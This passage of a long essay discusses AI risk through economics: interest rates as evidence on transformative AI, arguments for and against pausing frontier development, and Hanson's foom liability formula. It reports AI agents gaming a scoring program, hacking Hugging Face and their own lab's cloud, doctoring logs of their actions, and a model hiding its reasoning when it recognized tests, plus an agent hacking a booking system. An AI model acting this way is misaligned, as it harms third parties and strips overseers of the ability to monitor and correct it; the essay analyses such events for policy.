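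In early 2023 they applied this rule to the market. Real interest rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low, so they argued that either transformative AI was decades away or investors were badly wrong. They estimated that if investors were wrong, traders could make about $1 trillion from US government bonds alone. They considered this the best outside evidence on when such AI would arrive, but advised readers to treat it as one model among several.

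A 5 percent yearly risk amounts to a 79 percent chance of extinction within thirty years, which is much higher than most people worried about AI doom expect. To see what smaller estimates imply, suppose a bond pays $1 after *T* years and investors think there is a total probability *P* that nobody will be alive to spend it. Its yearly interest rate then has to rise by −ln(1 − *P*)/*T*.

| Chance of extinction before the bond pays | Added to a 10-year rate | Added to a 30-year rate |
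|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 10 percent | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 30 percent | 3.6 points | 1.2 points |
| 50 percent | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90 percent | 23 points | 7.7 points |

The table also applies to extreme wealth. A 10 percent chance that AI makes everyone so wealthy that an extra dollar hardly matters would raise the 30-year rate by the same 0.4 points. Interest rates can therefore show whether investors consider either outcome likely within a decade or two, but they are a poor test of whether investors see a 10 percent chance over thirty years.

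### Whether interest rates follow growth

The rule comes from theory, but earlier studies had found only a weak link between growth and real interest rates, or even a negative one. Chow and colleagues suspected that those studies mismeasured real rates by estimating expected inflation from past inflation. They instead used inflation-linked government bonds, whose payments rise with prices. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next ten to twenty years.

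They also used professional economists' forecasts for 89 countries, and found that real rates were higher where and when forecasters expected faster growth over the next ten years. To check that expected growth was the cause, they looked at bursts of valuable patents, which raise expected growth for reasons largely unrelated to interest rates, and found that real rates rose after those too. The abstract of their December 2024 revision, reproduced by Climateer Investing (2025), repeats the conclusion that higher growth expectations cause higher rates.

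This is reasonable evidence that the rule gets the direction right, but it comes from economies that grew by a few percent a year, and nobody has observed how rates behave when people expect 30 percent growth. The ten-year periods also overlap, and American inflation-linked bonds have existed only since the late 1990s, so there is room for little more than two separate decades.

Several things could keep rates low even if investors expected a boom. One is uncertainty, because people who fear a bad outcome save more as a precaution. With γ equal to 2, four extra points of expected growth would add eight points to the interest rate. If growth also became so uncertain that it typically missed the forecast by 20 points in a year, precautionary saving would cancel all eight. Another is new products. Cowen's Marginal Revolution post *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) presents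 Nicholas Decker's argument that AI might make goods much better, not just more plentiful. A dollar might then buy more happiness in the future than it does now, so people would save more and rates could fall.

Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could have this effect, but it breaks only the link between growth and interest rates. The prospect of extinction would still discourage saving. The weak point of the extinction argument is its assumption about how people behave, because even sincere pessimists seldom borrow heavily or spend their pensions. If people who expect doom keep saving as before, interest rates would stay low even if everyone expected it.

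### Real interest rates in 2026

The 30-year real interest rate on US government debt rose from 1.6 percent at the end of 2022 to 2.75 percent by March 2026. Halperin gave the newer figure in a Mercatus Center interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), and called it the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. The rate has probably not changed much since. An undated newsletter post by maxxwaring, *Are We in a Bubble?*, reports that the nominal 30-year rate touched a 19-year high of 5.2 percent, which would put the real rate at about 3 percent if investors expect inflation of a little over 2 percent.

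A rate of 2.75 percent is about what the rule gives for normal growth and no risk of extinction. But nobody can observe impatience directly. If it is 0.5 percent rather than 1 percent, the same rate is consistent with an extinction risk of 0.25 percent a year, or about 7 percent over thirty years, which is in the range the median researcher gave. Halperin calls the test a simple gut check. He thinks it rules out explosive growth in the near future, but not growth of 5 percent a year or an acceleration a few decades from now.

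If fear of extinction explained all of the rise in interest rates since 2022, investors would have raised their estimate of the risk over thirty years by almost 30 percentage points. Other causes are more plausible. Halperin mentions the Federal Reserve's fight against inflation and heavy borrowing by technology companies to build data centers. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch 2026) tests the AI explanation. It uses daily bond prices to estimate the natural rate, meaning the real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed, and adds up the changes in that rate in the three days around each major AI release. The natural rate has risen by about one point since 2020, but around AI releases it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch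 call the rest a puzzle.

Andrews and Farboodi found the same pattern in bond yields in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026). They studied 30 releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Most of the decline came around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

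If faster progress made investors more afraid of extinction, yields should have risen. Taken literally, the simple model implies that each release either lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited wealth, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.9 points. Investors are very unlikely to have started with a yearly chance that high, because the 30-year real rate was only 1.6 percent.

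Andrews and Farboodi also tested the extinction explanation. An ordinary government bond and an inflation-linked one are both worthless if nobody survives, so a change in the chance of extinction should not affect the ratio of their prices. That ratio did change for bonds with maturities of about nine years or more, so investors were revising their beliefs about worlds in which people survive.

Falling yields have other possible explanations. AI may be shifting income toward wealthy shareholders, who save more, or away from the more cautious people who buy government bonds. Faster growth could also make the government's debt safer, though the price of insurance against an American default barely moved around the model releases. If one of these effects is large, it could hide a small increase in fear of AI doom. Event studies also miss changes in opinion that happen gradually, on days when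 no company releases a model.

Shapira seems to accept that interest rates are a problem for him, since he headed that part of the October discussion "Interest Rates: Where Cowen Has Me." The likely reason is that his price of 20 times earnings can combine 12 percent growth with a 10 percent yearly risk of extinction only if investors still require a return of 7 percent. Under the interest-rate rule with γ equal to 1, ten extra points of growth should raise that return to 17 percent, and the shares would be worth less than seven times earnings. Today's share prices alone are compatible with a dangerous boom, but together with interest rates they are hard to reconcile with most investors expecting one soon.

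### Why investors could still be wrong

Prices reflect investors' beliefs, weighted by their money, and few investors may have thought much about extinction. In the simplest version of the model, with γ equal to 1, the interest rate reflects the average estimate of the risk, weighted by each person's spending. If people who account for 2 percent of spending believe in a 5 percent yearly risk and nobody else sees any, the rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points, which is too small to notice.

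The usual reply is that a few well-informed traders with plenty of capital can correct a price. This works well for company earnings, because companies report them every three months and traders who guessed right make money and trade more. Traders have had no such chance to profit from correctly predicting human extinction, so the process that makes markets good at forecasting profits doesn't operate here.

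Traders who think real rates are too low can still bet on a rise. At 2.75 percent, an inflation-linked bond that pays $1 in thirty years costs about 44 cents. If other investors became worried and the rate rose by one percentage point, the bond would fall to about 33 cents, and anyone who had shorted it would gain a quarter of its original price. But the bet pays off only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to spend the money. A trader who expects them to stay calm until the end has no reason to make it, even if certain of the danger.

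## The case against pausing AI and against giving the state more power over it

Low interest rates suggest that few investors expect AI doom soon, but governments still have to decide how much to do in case those investors are wrong. The question became practical in 2026 because people inside the AI companies began asking for ways to slow down. Hanson, Cowen and Cochrane oppose strong precaution because they think that doom is unlikely or unproven, that rivals (above all China) would go ahead, and that governments would misuse or keep the powers they gained. Other skeptics add that nobody could enforce a pause. Hanson also argues that progress has often depended on people failing to foresee it. He makes much of his case in *This time is always different*, a mid-2026 post on Overcoming Bias.

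### What people asked for in 2026

A pause usually means that companies stop training models more powerful than today's for a time. In 2026 many people began to talk about "pacing" instead, meaning slower progress without a halt.

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signers wanted the option to slow down later and did not call for a slowdown now.

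Amodei went further in his September 12 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier." In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause because models could not yet act on their own. According to CzechCrunch's *Schopnosti AI začaly děsit i šéfy firem, které ji vyvíjí*, he changed his mind when AI systems began to build their successors. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside the companies, with desks and badges, and publish their findings. Companies in democratic countries would then agree to limit the speed of unsupervised progress. For example, the maker of a model that could escape ordinary containment would need a certificate before going on. The last and hardest step would be an agreement with authoritarian countries. Ynet's *מנכ"ל אנתרופיק* reports that he wanted to gain a year or two and was not asking anyone to stop research. He did not name any product that Anthropic would delay.

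Later that month the heads of the AI companies signed a joint commitment at the White House. It amounts to a promise to police themselves, as Robert Wright put it in a conversation with Shapira.

### Whether a low probability of doom is enough

Someone who thinks doom is improbable may still favor a pause if it does little harm. Jones's figures allow a rough estimate of that harm. He values the rest of an average American's life at about 180 years of consumption. If AI adds half a percentage point a year to growth, as Cowen forecasts, a one-year pause leaves people about half a percent poorer in every later year. Over 40 years that adds up to a fifth of a year's consumption, equivalent to a 0.11 percent chance of death. If AI would also have halved a death rate of 1 percent a year, the delay adds another 0.5 percent chance of dying for each person.

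Suppose, for illustration, that a one-year pause removes a tenth of the risk of extinction:

| What AI would bring | Cost of a one-year pause, as a chance of death | The pause is worthwhile if the risk of extinction is above |
|---|---|---|
| Half a point of extra growth | 0.11% | 1.1% |
| The same, and half the death rate | 0.6% | 6% |
| Eight points of extra growth | 1.8% | 18% |
| The same, and half the death rate | 2.3% | 23% |

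These figures ignore future generations. They also assume that a given percentage gain in consumption is worth as much to rich people as to poor people. If it is worth less to the rich, the last two thresholds fall.

Hanson puts the chance of foom at much less than 1 percent, so he can oppose a pause on that ground alone. The median AI researcher's estimate of 5 to 10 percent is too high for that, since it is well above the first threshold and close to the second. Cowen has a harder time using the argument because he forecasts slow growth, which means a delay would sacrifice little output. The weakest assumption is that a year's pause would cut the risk by a tenth, since nobody has measured how much a year improves safety.

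Delaying new models also does less harm when adoption is slow. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and people could keep using the present ones, which are far from fully exploited. *Data-centre slowdown*, a November 2026 column in Mint, makes the same observation about business, noting that AI has begun to solve famous mathematical problems but the columnist's bank still can't offer a reliable chatbot. If bottlenecks are what limits AI's effect on the economy, a better model released a year later will often reach firms that could not have used it sooner. Cowen's argument that change will be slow therefore weakens his argument against slowing frontier development, though less so for medical research, where a better model might find a drug that no present model can.

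A slowdown might also cause a recession. Dayen's *Will an AI Slowdown Tank the Economy?* (2026) describes AI investment as the only thing holding up the American economy. Yglesias replies that the resources now going into AI would not otherwise sit idle. He is probably right over several years, but electricians and chip factories can't switch to other work in a month, so a sudden stop would do much more damage than a gradual one.

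### Whether anyone could enforce a pause

A reader of Hanson's post wrote that a pause "will never fly" because AI research is too distributed, accessible and valuable. People who favor a pause answer that the most advanced systems are not very accessible. Training one takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, which only a few firms can make, in data centers that use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors could count the chips and check what their owners do with them. A plan by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, relies on such checks, according to Axios' *First look*. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown" that delayed superintelligence until 2040, and companies would open almost everything except the models themselves to outside scrutiny.

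Limits on hardware weaken over time because better algorithms let companies do more with the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, companies under a fixed limit could therefore do nine times as much with the same computing power. If the trend continued until 2040, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost around $200. A slowdown would presumably slow the trend too, since companies find better algorithms by running experiments. Even so, the longer a pause lasts, the more people inspectors have to watch, so hardware checks suit the year or two that Amodei has in mind much better than a fourteen-year delay.

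Companies could also limit their progress instead of their chips. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that in November OpenAI published its models' perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a text, and proposed that the industry use it to pace progress. A rule such as "perplexity may fall by this much a year" would be easy to understand. However, perplexity covers only the first stage of training, so the rule would miss much of what companies gain later by teaching models to reason or act as agents.

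The argument that nobody could enforce a pause is hard to reconcile with the argument that enforcing one would create a tyranny. Hanson does not claim that enforcement is impossible. He writes that the powers a committee would need to impose a global pause seem "scary huge," which suggests that governments might manage it but do too much harm in the process.

### Whether China would go ahead

In a March essay, Cowen (2023) wrote that AI might extend American dominance a little longer because Americans led the field, and that waiting would mean facing a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. He saw no prospect of international cooperation, since governments could not even revive the World Trade Organization or stop the war in Ukraine. He described a more specific benefit in The Long Game's *AI With a Western Soul* (2026), saying that the smartest AIs are very Western in outlook and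 that this is arguably the biggest "soft power win" in history.

Events have partly supported him on cooperation. The historian Niall Ferguson wrote in June that he saw little sign of an arms-control agreement on AI (Ferguson 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). After Amodei's essay, China rejected his call to slow down. This is a strong objection to the United States slowing down alone for long, because Chinese models have consistently stayed only a few months behind. If American companies moved at half speed for two years while Chinese companies kept their present pace, a four-month lead would become an eight-month deficit. The real deficit would probably be smaller, because Chinese companies learn a good deal from American models.

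The objection applies much less to an agreed slowdown, or to preparing for one. The signatories of the July letter cited competition between countries as the reason to develop tools for slowing everyone down together. The objection also doesn't establish that losing the lead is worse than racing. If, for example, racing raised the chance of extinction from 5 to 10 percent and lowered the chance that China ends up ahead from 60 to 20 percent, it would be worthwhile only if a Chinese lead were at least an eighth as bad as extinction. Some people may think it is, but Cowen does not compare the two. And if a company loses control of its AI, it matters little to the victims whether the company is American or Chinese.

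The lead may not last, either. The Mint columnist expects the first company with a self-improving model to gain a month or two before others catch up or overtake it. Hanson would presumably agree, since he doubts that any one project could pull far ahead. But if leads are always brief, a country loses less by slowing down, because it can catch up again too. The argument from China is strongest if a small lead can become permanent, which is close to the foom scenario that Hanson rejects. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) criticizes the arms-race comparison itself, because AI can help many economies grow at once and is not a zero-sum contest.

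### Powers that outlast the emergency

Cowen's fear of empowering the state, which he expressed on EconTalk, has a historical basis. The US government began withholding income tax from wages in 1943 to pay for the war and still does, but it ended gasoline rationing as soon as the war was over. Governments seem more likely to keep powers that bring them money or convenience than ones that annoy voters every day. They could well want to keep control over the best AI.

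The US government exercised this power on a Friday evening in June 2026. Mowshowitz recounts in *AI #173* that the White House used export controls to shut down two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Officials said users had found a way around Fable's safeguards by asking it to fix some code, which could show them where the code's weaknesses were. Older models found the same weaknesses easily, and Mowshowitz argues that a model that writes secure code can't avoid revealing such weaknesses.

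In *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Shapira said the government had acted "like a clown show" but was pleased that it had shown it could stop a model. His interviewer, Prakash Narayanan, saw "a small tyranny" in the episode and thought such improvised regulation looked selective and almost vengeful. After June, it is hard to claim that governments can't stop a model's release. But officials with little understanding of the technology acted against a single company, overnight and for a weak reason, which is what Cochrane and Cowen expect of them. The episode did not keep Anthropic from the market for long, since the company launched Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1. It also concerned the sale of finished models, and a government would need different powers to limit their training.

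Cochrane also argues in "AI, Society, and Democracy: Just Relax" that rules on how AI communicates could amount to censorship and so damage the democracy they are meant to protect, according to *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI*. He prefers to rely on competition, the rule of law and stronger democratic institutions.

In a passage that The Volokh Conspiracy quotes and Cochrane attacks, Acemoglu warns that disrupting complex social and economic relations can have all kinds of unforeseen consequences. Cowen starts from nearly the same premise, that nobody can foresee the effects of a radical technology, but draws the opposite conclusion. Cochrane argues that regulators can't foresee the effects of their rules either.

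Cochrane also wants evidence of a market failure before anyone regulates, and the AI companies' conduct provides some. A company that releases a dangerous model gets the revenue, while everyone shares the risk. If it holds back, it loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. Economists recognize this as a collective action problem, in which each company would prefer that all of them slow down but none gains by slowing down first. Rodriguez reports that since 2025 OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a risky system without similar safeguards. OpenAI did pause its largest training run for a few weeks in the summer of 2026 because its new model, Astra, was so good at hacking. Outside testers then found that Astra recognized about half of its tests as tests and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone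 was reading it. They told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. Cochrane could still say that there is no evidence that regulation would help, which his test also requires.

### The companies' own interests

Public choice economists assume that officials pursue their own interests, as other people do. Applied to AI companies, the same assumption gives reasons to distrust both their wish to race and their requests for a slowdown. Dayen argues that slowing down benefits Anthropic and OpenAI financially. If competitors agreed to improve their products more slowly, each could save a fortune without losing customers. In most industries this would be an illegal cartel, which is why Amodei asked the government to coordinate the agreement and exempt it from antitrust law. At the time, according to Ynet, Anthropic was preparing a share sale that might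 raise up to $100 billion. A company already in the lead could also gain from rules that make it more expensive to catch up. In *AI #191*, Mowshowitz writes that a leaked bill Anthropic had been offering to members of Congress is similar to an existing proposal, the FRONTIER Act, but weaker.

The companies may be self-interested and still be right about the danger. A firm that sincerely feared its own products and a firm that wanted to save money would both ask for an industry-wide slowdown and refuse to slow down alone, so their requests are poor evidence of either motive. Economists can still judge a proposal by its terms. For example, an antitrust exemption that expired after two years and covered only safety checkpoints would be much less useful to a cartel than an open-ended one.

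People who fear the state also have reason to worry about what happens without a pause. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Hanson warned in October 2026 that whenever people put AIs in charge of something important, powerful parties will press AI companies to slant the AIs in those parties' favor. A government that wanted to control what people read or how courts decide would find this easier if a handful of companies supplied everyone's AI. A rushed race might be as likely as regulation to leave so few suppliers.

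### What the record of blocked changes shows

In his mid-2026 post, Hanson observes that nearly every big change of the last few centuries was unprecedented in some respect. He says people who feared one of these changes had usually welcomed earlier ones, and could describe scenarios in which the new one led to huge losses. They often blocked a change in some large region for a time, and on average this went badly for the region. Hanson therefore wants concrete reasons to expect AI to be unusually bad. He accepts that AIs may be smarter than people, may lie, and may change society faster, but doesn't think these differences put AI in a different class from past big changes. He rejects the claim that AIs will merge into a single agent.

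When a reader asked for an example of a change that opponents had blocked indefinitely, Hanson named nuclear energy. Another reader replied that the United States has 94 operating reactors and China 63, citing unchecked figures from an AI search tool. Hanson answered that nuclear energy's potential was vastly larger. He was probably right, but the record of blocked technologies is then hard to measure, because that requires estimating how much good a technology would have done if people had used it more.

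A reader also objected that Hanson's evidence comes from regions that blocked a change while others went ahead, so people could compare them. A worldwide pause would leave no region to compare with. A region that refuses a technology also loses its benefits but can't save itself from a global disaster that others cause, so the regional evidence includes the losses from blocking but not the largest possible benefit, which is preventing such a disaster.

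Humanity's long record of surviving big changes can't rule out a modest risk of extinction from such changes. If each of a hundred big changes had carried a 3 percent risk, humanity would have had about a 5 percent chance of surviving them all. If each had carried a 1 percent risk, the chance would have been 37 percent. The record is therefore good evidence against a 10 percent risk from a typical big change, but weak evidence against a 1 percent risk, which by the earlier estimate can be enough to justify a short pause.

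Hanson's argument that public ignorance has protected progress has a similar weakness. In April 2023, he wrote on Overcoming Bias that he feared chatbots had made the future too vivid, and that the world would vote to stop AI, then the next big change, until progress ended. His argument explains why voters might block a good change, but they would react the same way to a bad one. It supports going ahead with AI only if one already thinks AI resembles the changes that turned out well.

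In his strongest point in the later post, he argues that governments have blocked changes and later given way to outside forces, but that we have not seen a committee with the power to hold back a big change until it looked good, and then let it through. Drug regulators do something like this every year, though for one product at a time. In 1974 biologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined genes from different species, and they resumed them under safety rules after a conference the following year. That pause was voluntary and involved few laboratories and little money, so it is a much easier case than AI. But it shows that people can end a pause when they have decided in advance what they are waiting for, as Amodei's checkpoints would require.

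Hanson adds that people learn about AI mostly by using it, so they would learn little during a pause. But if a pause covered only more powerful models, researchers could keep studying current ones, including why a model recognizes when it is being tested. They would learn less about dangers that appear only in stronger systems. If companies kept buying chips during the pause, AI abilities could jump suddenly when it ended, and Hanson considers such lumpy progress the most dangerous kind.

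### How the economists responded

Hanson does not seem to have changed his mind. In *AI is Acceleration*, published on Overcoming Bias in February 2026, he wrote that recent events had not taught us much more about AI's social impact. He thinks most complaints about AI are complaints about the future, which AI only brings closer. But people have less time to prepare for a problem that AI brings forward. Hanson's own example is sudden job loss, which he wants people to insure against. Despite his worries about cultural drift, he sees little prospect of slowing change overall. Caplan still scoffs at the prospect of extinction.

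Cowen has changed his forecast more than his advice. In February, Marginal Revolution's *Recursive self-improvement from AI models* (2026) noted that OpenAI had moved to a much more powerful version of its coding model in less than two months, and suggested that updates might soon arrive monthly as models helped to improve themselves. This is a long way from the "predictive language model" of 2023. In September, the journalist Ezra Klein called for a ban on such self-improvement, and two days later Cowen took up the question in a post listed in Shapira's *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (2026). Shapira and Wright still counted him as an opponent in October, when they headed part of their conversation "National Treasure, Net Negative on AI."

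James Pethokoukis, who writes the pro-growth newsletter *Faster, Please!*, long doubted that governments would slow AI, partly because of competition with China and political division at home. After the July letter, he wrote in *FP! Week In Review #43* (Pethokoukis 2026) that fear of self-improving AI might produce a slowdown after all. He still dislikes long delays. In *FP! Week In Review #41*, he objected to the economics of the AI Futures Project's plan for a slowdown, in which output grows 50 percent in 2032 and then by an average of 100 percent a year through 2037. That would make the economy roughly fifty times larger in six years.

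Dean Ball, a policy writer who recently joined OpenAI, supports laws that would keep humans in real control of AI development. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), he distinguishes development without that control from the ordinary use of AI to improve AI. He fears that campaigners will come to oppose both, much as he thinks the climate movement went from opposing carbon emissions to opposing growth in general. The distinction has mattered more since METR reported that Anthropic's rate of improvement had doubled. Skeptics answer that Anthropic redacted much of the data and that its spending on computing has grown even faster than its models' abilities.

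Noah Smith has moved furthest from skepticism. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, he introduced a proposal by Tim Fist and Saif Khan and wrote that there is a substantial chance that AI will kill most people within a decade or two by designing viruses. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favors faster innovation, recommend preparing now for a possible slowdown, with measures that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated. Several objections to a pause don't apply to their proposal, because preparing would barely slow growth and would give China no lead. Hanson's objection to the powers themselves still applies, since a government that has built the tools for a slowdown may use them for something else.

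Other economists want to steer AI more than they want to slow it. Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that you must "have your head in the sand" to deny what the models can now do, but he won't rely on a vague belief that everything will work out. The economists who signed the July statement asked for incentives, guardrails and institutions that would make AI complement workers. In Cato Institute's *AI must we act now*, the host asked Cochrane whether politicians can ever steer a new technology without suppressing innovation or protecting the largest companies. That concern is a serious objection to a government choosing which products AI firms should make, but it applies less to a rule about containing dangerous models, because officials do not have to know which uses of AI will prove valuable.

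## Liability, insurance and other market instruments for AI catastrophe

People who oppose a pause still have to explain what will make AI companies careful. Hanson (2023), in *Foom Liability*, proposes a compromise that would make the companies pay heavily for accidents that resemble the early stages of a catastrophe. He doubts that "foom" will happen, meaning that one AI project will suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, but he doesn't want policy to depend on anyone's estimate of the risk, including his own. He therefore looked for a rule that would help a great deal if foom is likely and cost little if it isn't.

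### How foom liability would work

Hanson reasons that for every AI that kills everyone, there are probably many more that try something similar and fail. They might hide their plans badly, lose the struggle for control, or lack some crucial ability. If companies have to pay large sums for these near misses, their efforts to avoid them will also make extinction less likely.

When a reader asked what counts as a near miss, Hanson answered that it is any event in which one party hurts another despite a duty not to, an AI brings about the harm, and at least one of eight conditions holds:

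1. The AI was improving itself.
2. It was an agent.
3. It could do a wide range of tasks.
4. It deceived people intentionally.
5. Its owner monitored it negligently.
6. Its values had changed greatly.
7. It fought its owner for control of itself.
8. It stole property from someone other than its owner.

The company would be strictly liable, careful or not, because nobody yet knows how much care is enough. It would owe

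D = (M + H) × F^N

where *H* is the harm to the victims and *N* is the number of conditions that contributed to it. Lawmakers would choose *M*, which must be above zero, and *F*, which must be above one. Any company at substantial risk would also have to carry liability insurance, to prove that it could pay.

*M* makes an event expensive even if it does almost no damage, and *F* determines how quickly the penalty rises with each condition met. Suppose *M* is $1 million, *H* is $10 million and *F* is 2. If four conditions are met, the company owes 16 times $11 million, or $176 million. If all eight are met, it owes 256 times $11 million, or about $2.8 billion. Avoiding any one condition halves the bill, so a company that can't make its AI harmless still has a reason to pay for better monitoring.

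Hanson added in 2024 that victims should receive not much more than *D* (he presumably meant *H*) and that the rest should go to a much more diffuse recipient, because people could profit by getting in the way of an AI accident if victims kept everything. Yudkowsky, who disagrees with Hanson about almost everything else here, said he "could see it actually helping" if governments enforced it worldwide.

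### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems, and some of the test problems may have been impossible. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on a board that nobody had authorized. They found a way to fake the answers, but worried that the automatic scoring program would detect it. About 700 then joined in breaking into Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. About a week after the attack, and four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible.

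According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, but OpenAI staff decided that the test did not need to stop.

Hanson's formula was never law, but we can try it on this case:

| Condition | Did it contribute to the harm? |
|---|---|
| Agent | Yes |
| Theft from others | Yes: the agents copied private code and login credentials |
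| Intentional deception | Probably: they altered records of their own actions, though OpenAI could argue that software has no intentions |
| Negligent monitoring | Probably: staff saw warnings and let the test continue, though OpenAI could argue that the danger was new |
| Wide range of tasks | Disputable: the models were general, but OpenAI had given them a narrow job |
| Fighting the owner for control | Disputable: they escaped OpenAI's limits, but apparently to pass the test and not to gain independence |
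| Greatly changed values | Doubtful: they pursued a test score, as their training had taught them to |
| Self-improvement | No clear sign of it, though they taught one another better methods |

The condition about values shows how hard some of these questions are. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, in *Scientific American*, described an agent that pursued its objective far beyond what the researchers intended, which suggests that the objective itself had not changed. But CyberScoop reports that OpenAI found training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in unintended ways, and that it called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. A lawyer for the victims could present that as a change in values.

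Two conditions contributed on the reading most favorable to OpenAI, and seven did on the harshest plausible reading. If Hugging Face lost $10 million (a made-up figure), and *M* and *F* were as above, OpenAI would owe $44 million on the first reading and $1.4 billion on the second.

OpenAI would have owed nothing for a later event. On July 19, Axios reports, the agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. An AI that takes over its owner's computers is arguably closer to foom than one that breaks into another company's, but the formula requires harm to someone else, and the direct victim was OpenAI. The company had its own reasons to prevent this, but the penalty is meant to make companies consider the danger to outsiders, which may have been just as great.

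### Whether it costs little if foom is unlikely

A reader worried that strict liability would greatly slow progress. Hanson evidently replied that if near misses are rare, lawsuits will be rare too, and the effect on the industry will be modest. The reply is unsigned, but it refers to near misses "as I've defined them."

That was more convincing in 2023 than it is now, because two of the eight conditions now describe ordinary products. Most advanced chatbots can do a wide range of tasks, and companies sell many of them as agents. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. Suppose the person removed lost $30, and a court found that three conditions were met, including theft. The table compares this case with the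 break-in above and with an imaginary AI that tries to seize control and does only $10,000 of harm before someone stops it.

| Event | Penalty if *M* = $1 million and *F* = 2 | Penalty if *M* = $1,000 and *F* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost place in a fitness class, three conditions | $8 million | $129,000 |
| Break-in with $10 million of harm, four conditions | $176 million | $6.3 billion |
| Failed attempt to seize control, eight conditions | $259 million | $4.3 billion |

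With the first pair of numbers, a $30 loss costs $8 million. With the second pair, an ordinary break-in costs more than an attempt to seize control. Other numbers don't fix this, because if lawmakers want the break-in to cost less than $1 billion and the failed takeover to cost more, the fitness class has to cost more than $2 million. The formula would work better if the conditions had different weights, since fighting an owner for control is much more alarming than being an agent.

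Compulsory insurance adds a smaller cost. *Efficient liability law with costly insurance* (Franzoni 2026) cites evidence that insurers often charge 30 to 40 percent on top of what they expect to pay out. A company that expects $100 million a year in claims would therefore pay an extra $30 million to $40 million a year, which the largest AI companies could easily afford.

Hanson's hope of avoiding arguments about risk also faces a legal difficulty. He says courts apply strict liability to unfamiliar activities because it is hard to judge how much care they need. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who also favors strict liability for AI, describes a narrower rule in *Your AI Breaks It?*, under which the activity must be uncommon and must create large risks to others even when people are careful. To apply that rule to AI, a court would first have to decide that AI is very dangerous, which is what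 the two sides dispute. A legislature could settle the matter by statute, but its members would also need some opinion about the danger.

### Near misses that never happen, and ones that nobody reports

Many people who fear foom don't expect near misses, because they argue that an AI clever enough to take over would be clever enough to wait until it was sure to win. Companies would then learn nothing from penalties for failed attempts, because the first attempt would succeed.

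In Filan's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says liability can work without many near misses, as long as each dangerous system is very likely to cause one before it causes a catastrophe. He says an AI might act too early because it cares only about a narrow task and doesn't mind getting caught afterwards, or because it expects its makers to change its goals if it waits. But if some kinds of disaster come without near misses, he says, society will need other policies for them.

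Events in 2026 give some support to Hanson and Weil. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during testing. Mild near misses are evidently common for today's AIs, which often get caught. This is weaker evidence about later systems that are better at hiding.

Companies may also hide near misses. Suppose disclosing an incident would cost a company $176 million, and there is a 10 percent chance that anyone else will find out if it stays silent. Silence then costs $17.6 million on average. An unsigned reply to a reader, presumably Hanson's, says that firms will try to prevent even near misses that would go undetected, because the same precautions prevent the detected ones. That is probably true, but it gives a company no reason to disclose a near miss that has already happened.

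Victims might not sue either. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* reports that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wanted the law to change but said the company would not take legal action "at this time." AI companies are often customers or partners of the businesses their agents might harm. Under Hanson's 2024 addition, a victim would collect little more than its own loss, so it would gain hardly anything from proving a sixth or seventh condition.

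Hanson's separate proposal, fine-insured bounties, could help. The law would set a fine for each offense and require everyone to carry insurance that guarantees payment, and the first person to prove an offense would earn a bounty. If the bounty were a tenth of a $176 million fine, an employee who exposed a hidden near miss would get $17.6 million. With a reward that large, few secrets known to fifty people would stay secret. But managers would tell fewer people about accidents, including fewer of the engineers who could learn from them.

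Lower penalties for companies that report promptly would reduce this problem. If reporting halved the penalty, a company would do better to report whenever it thought the chance of exposure was above 50 percent, and bounties could raise the chance above that level.

### Weil's punitive damages

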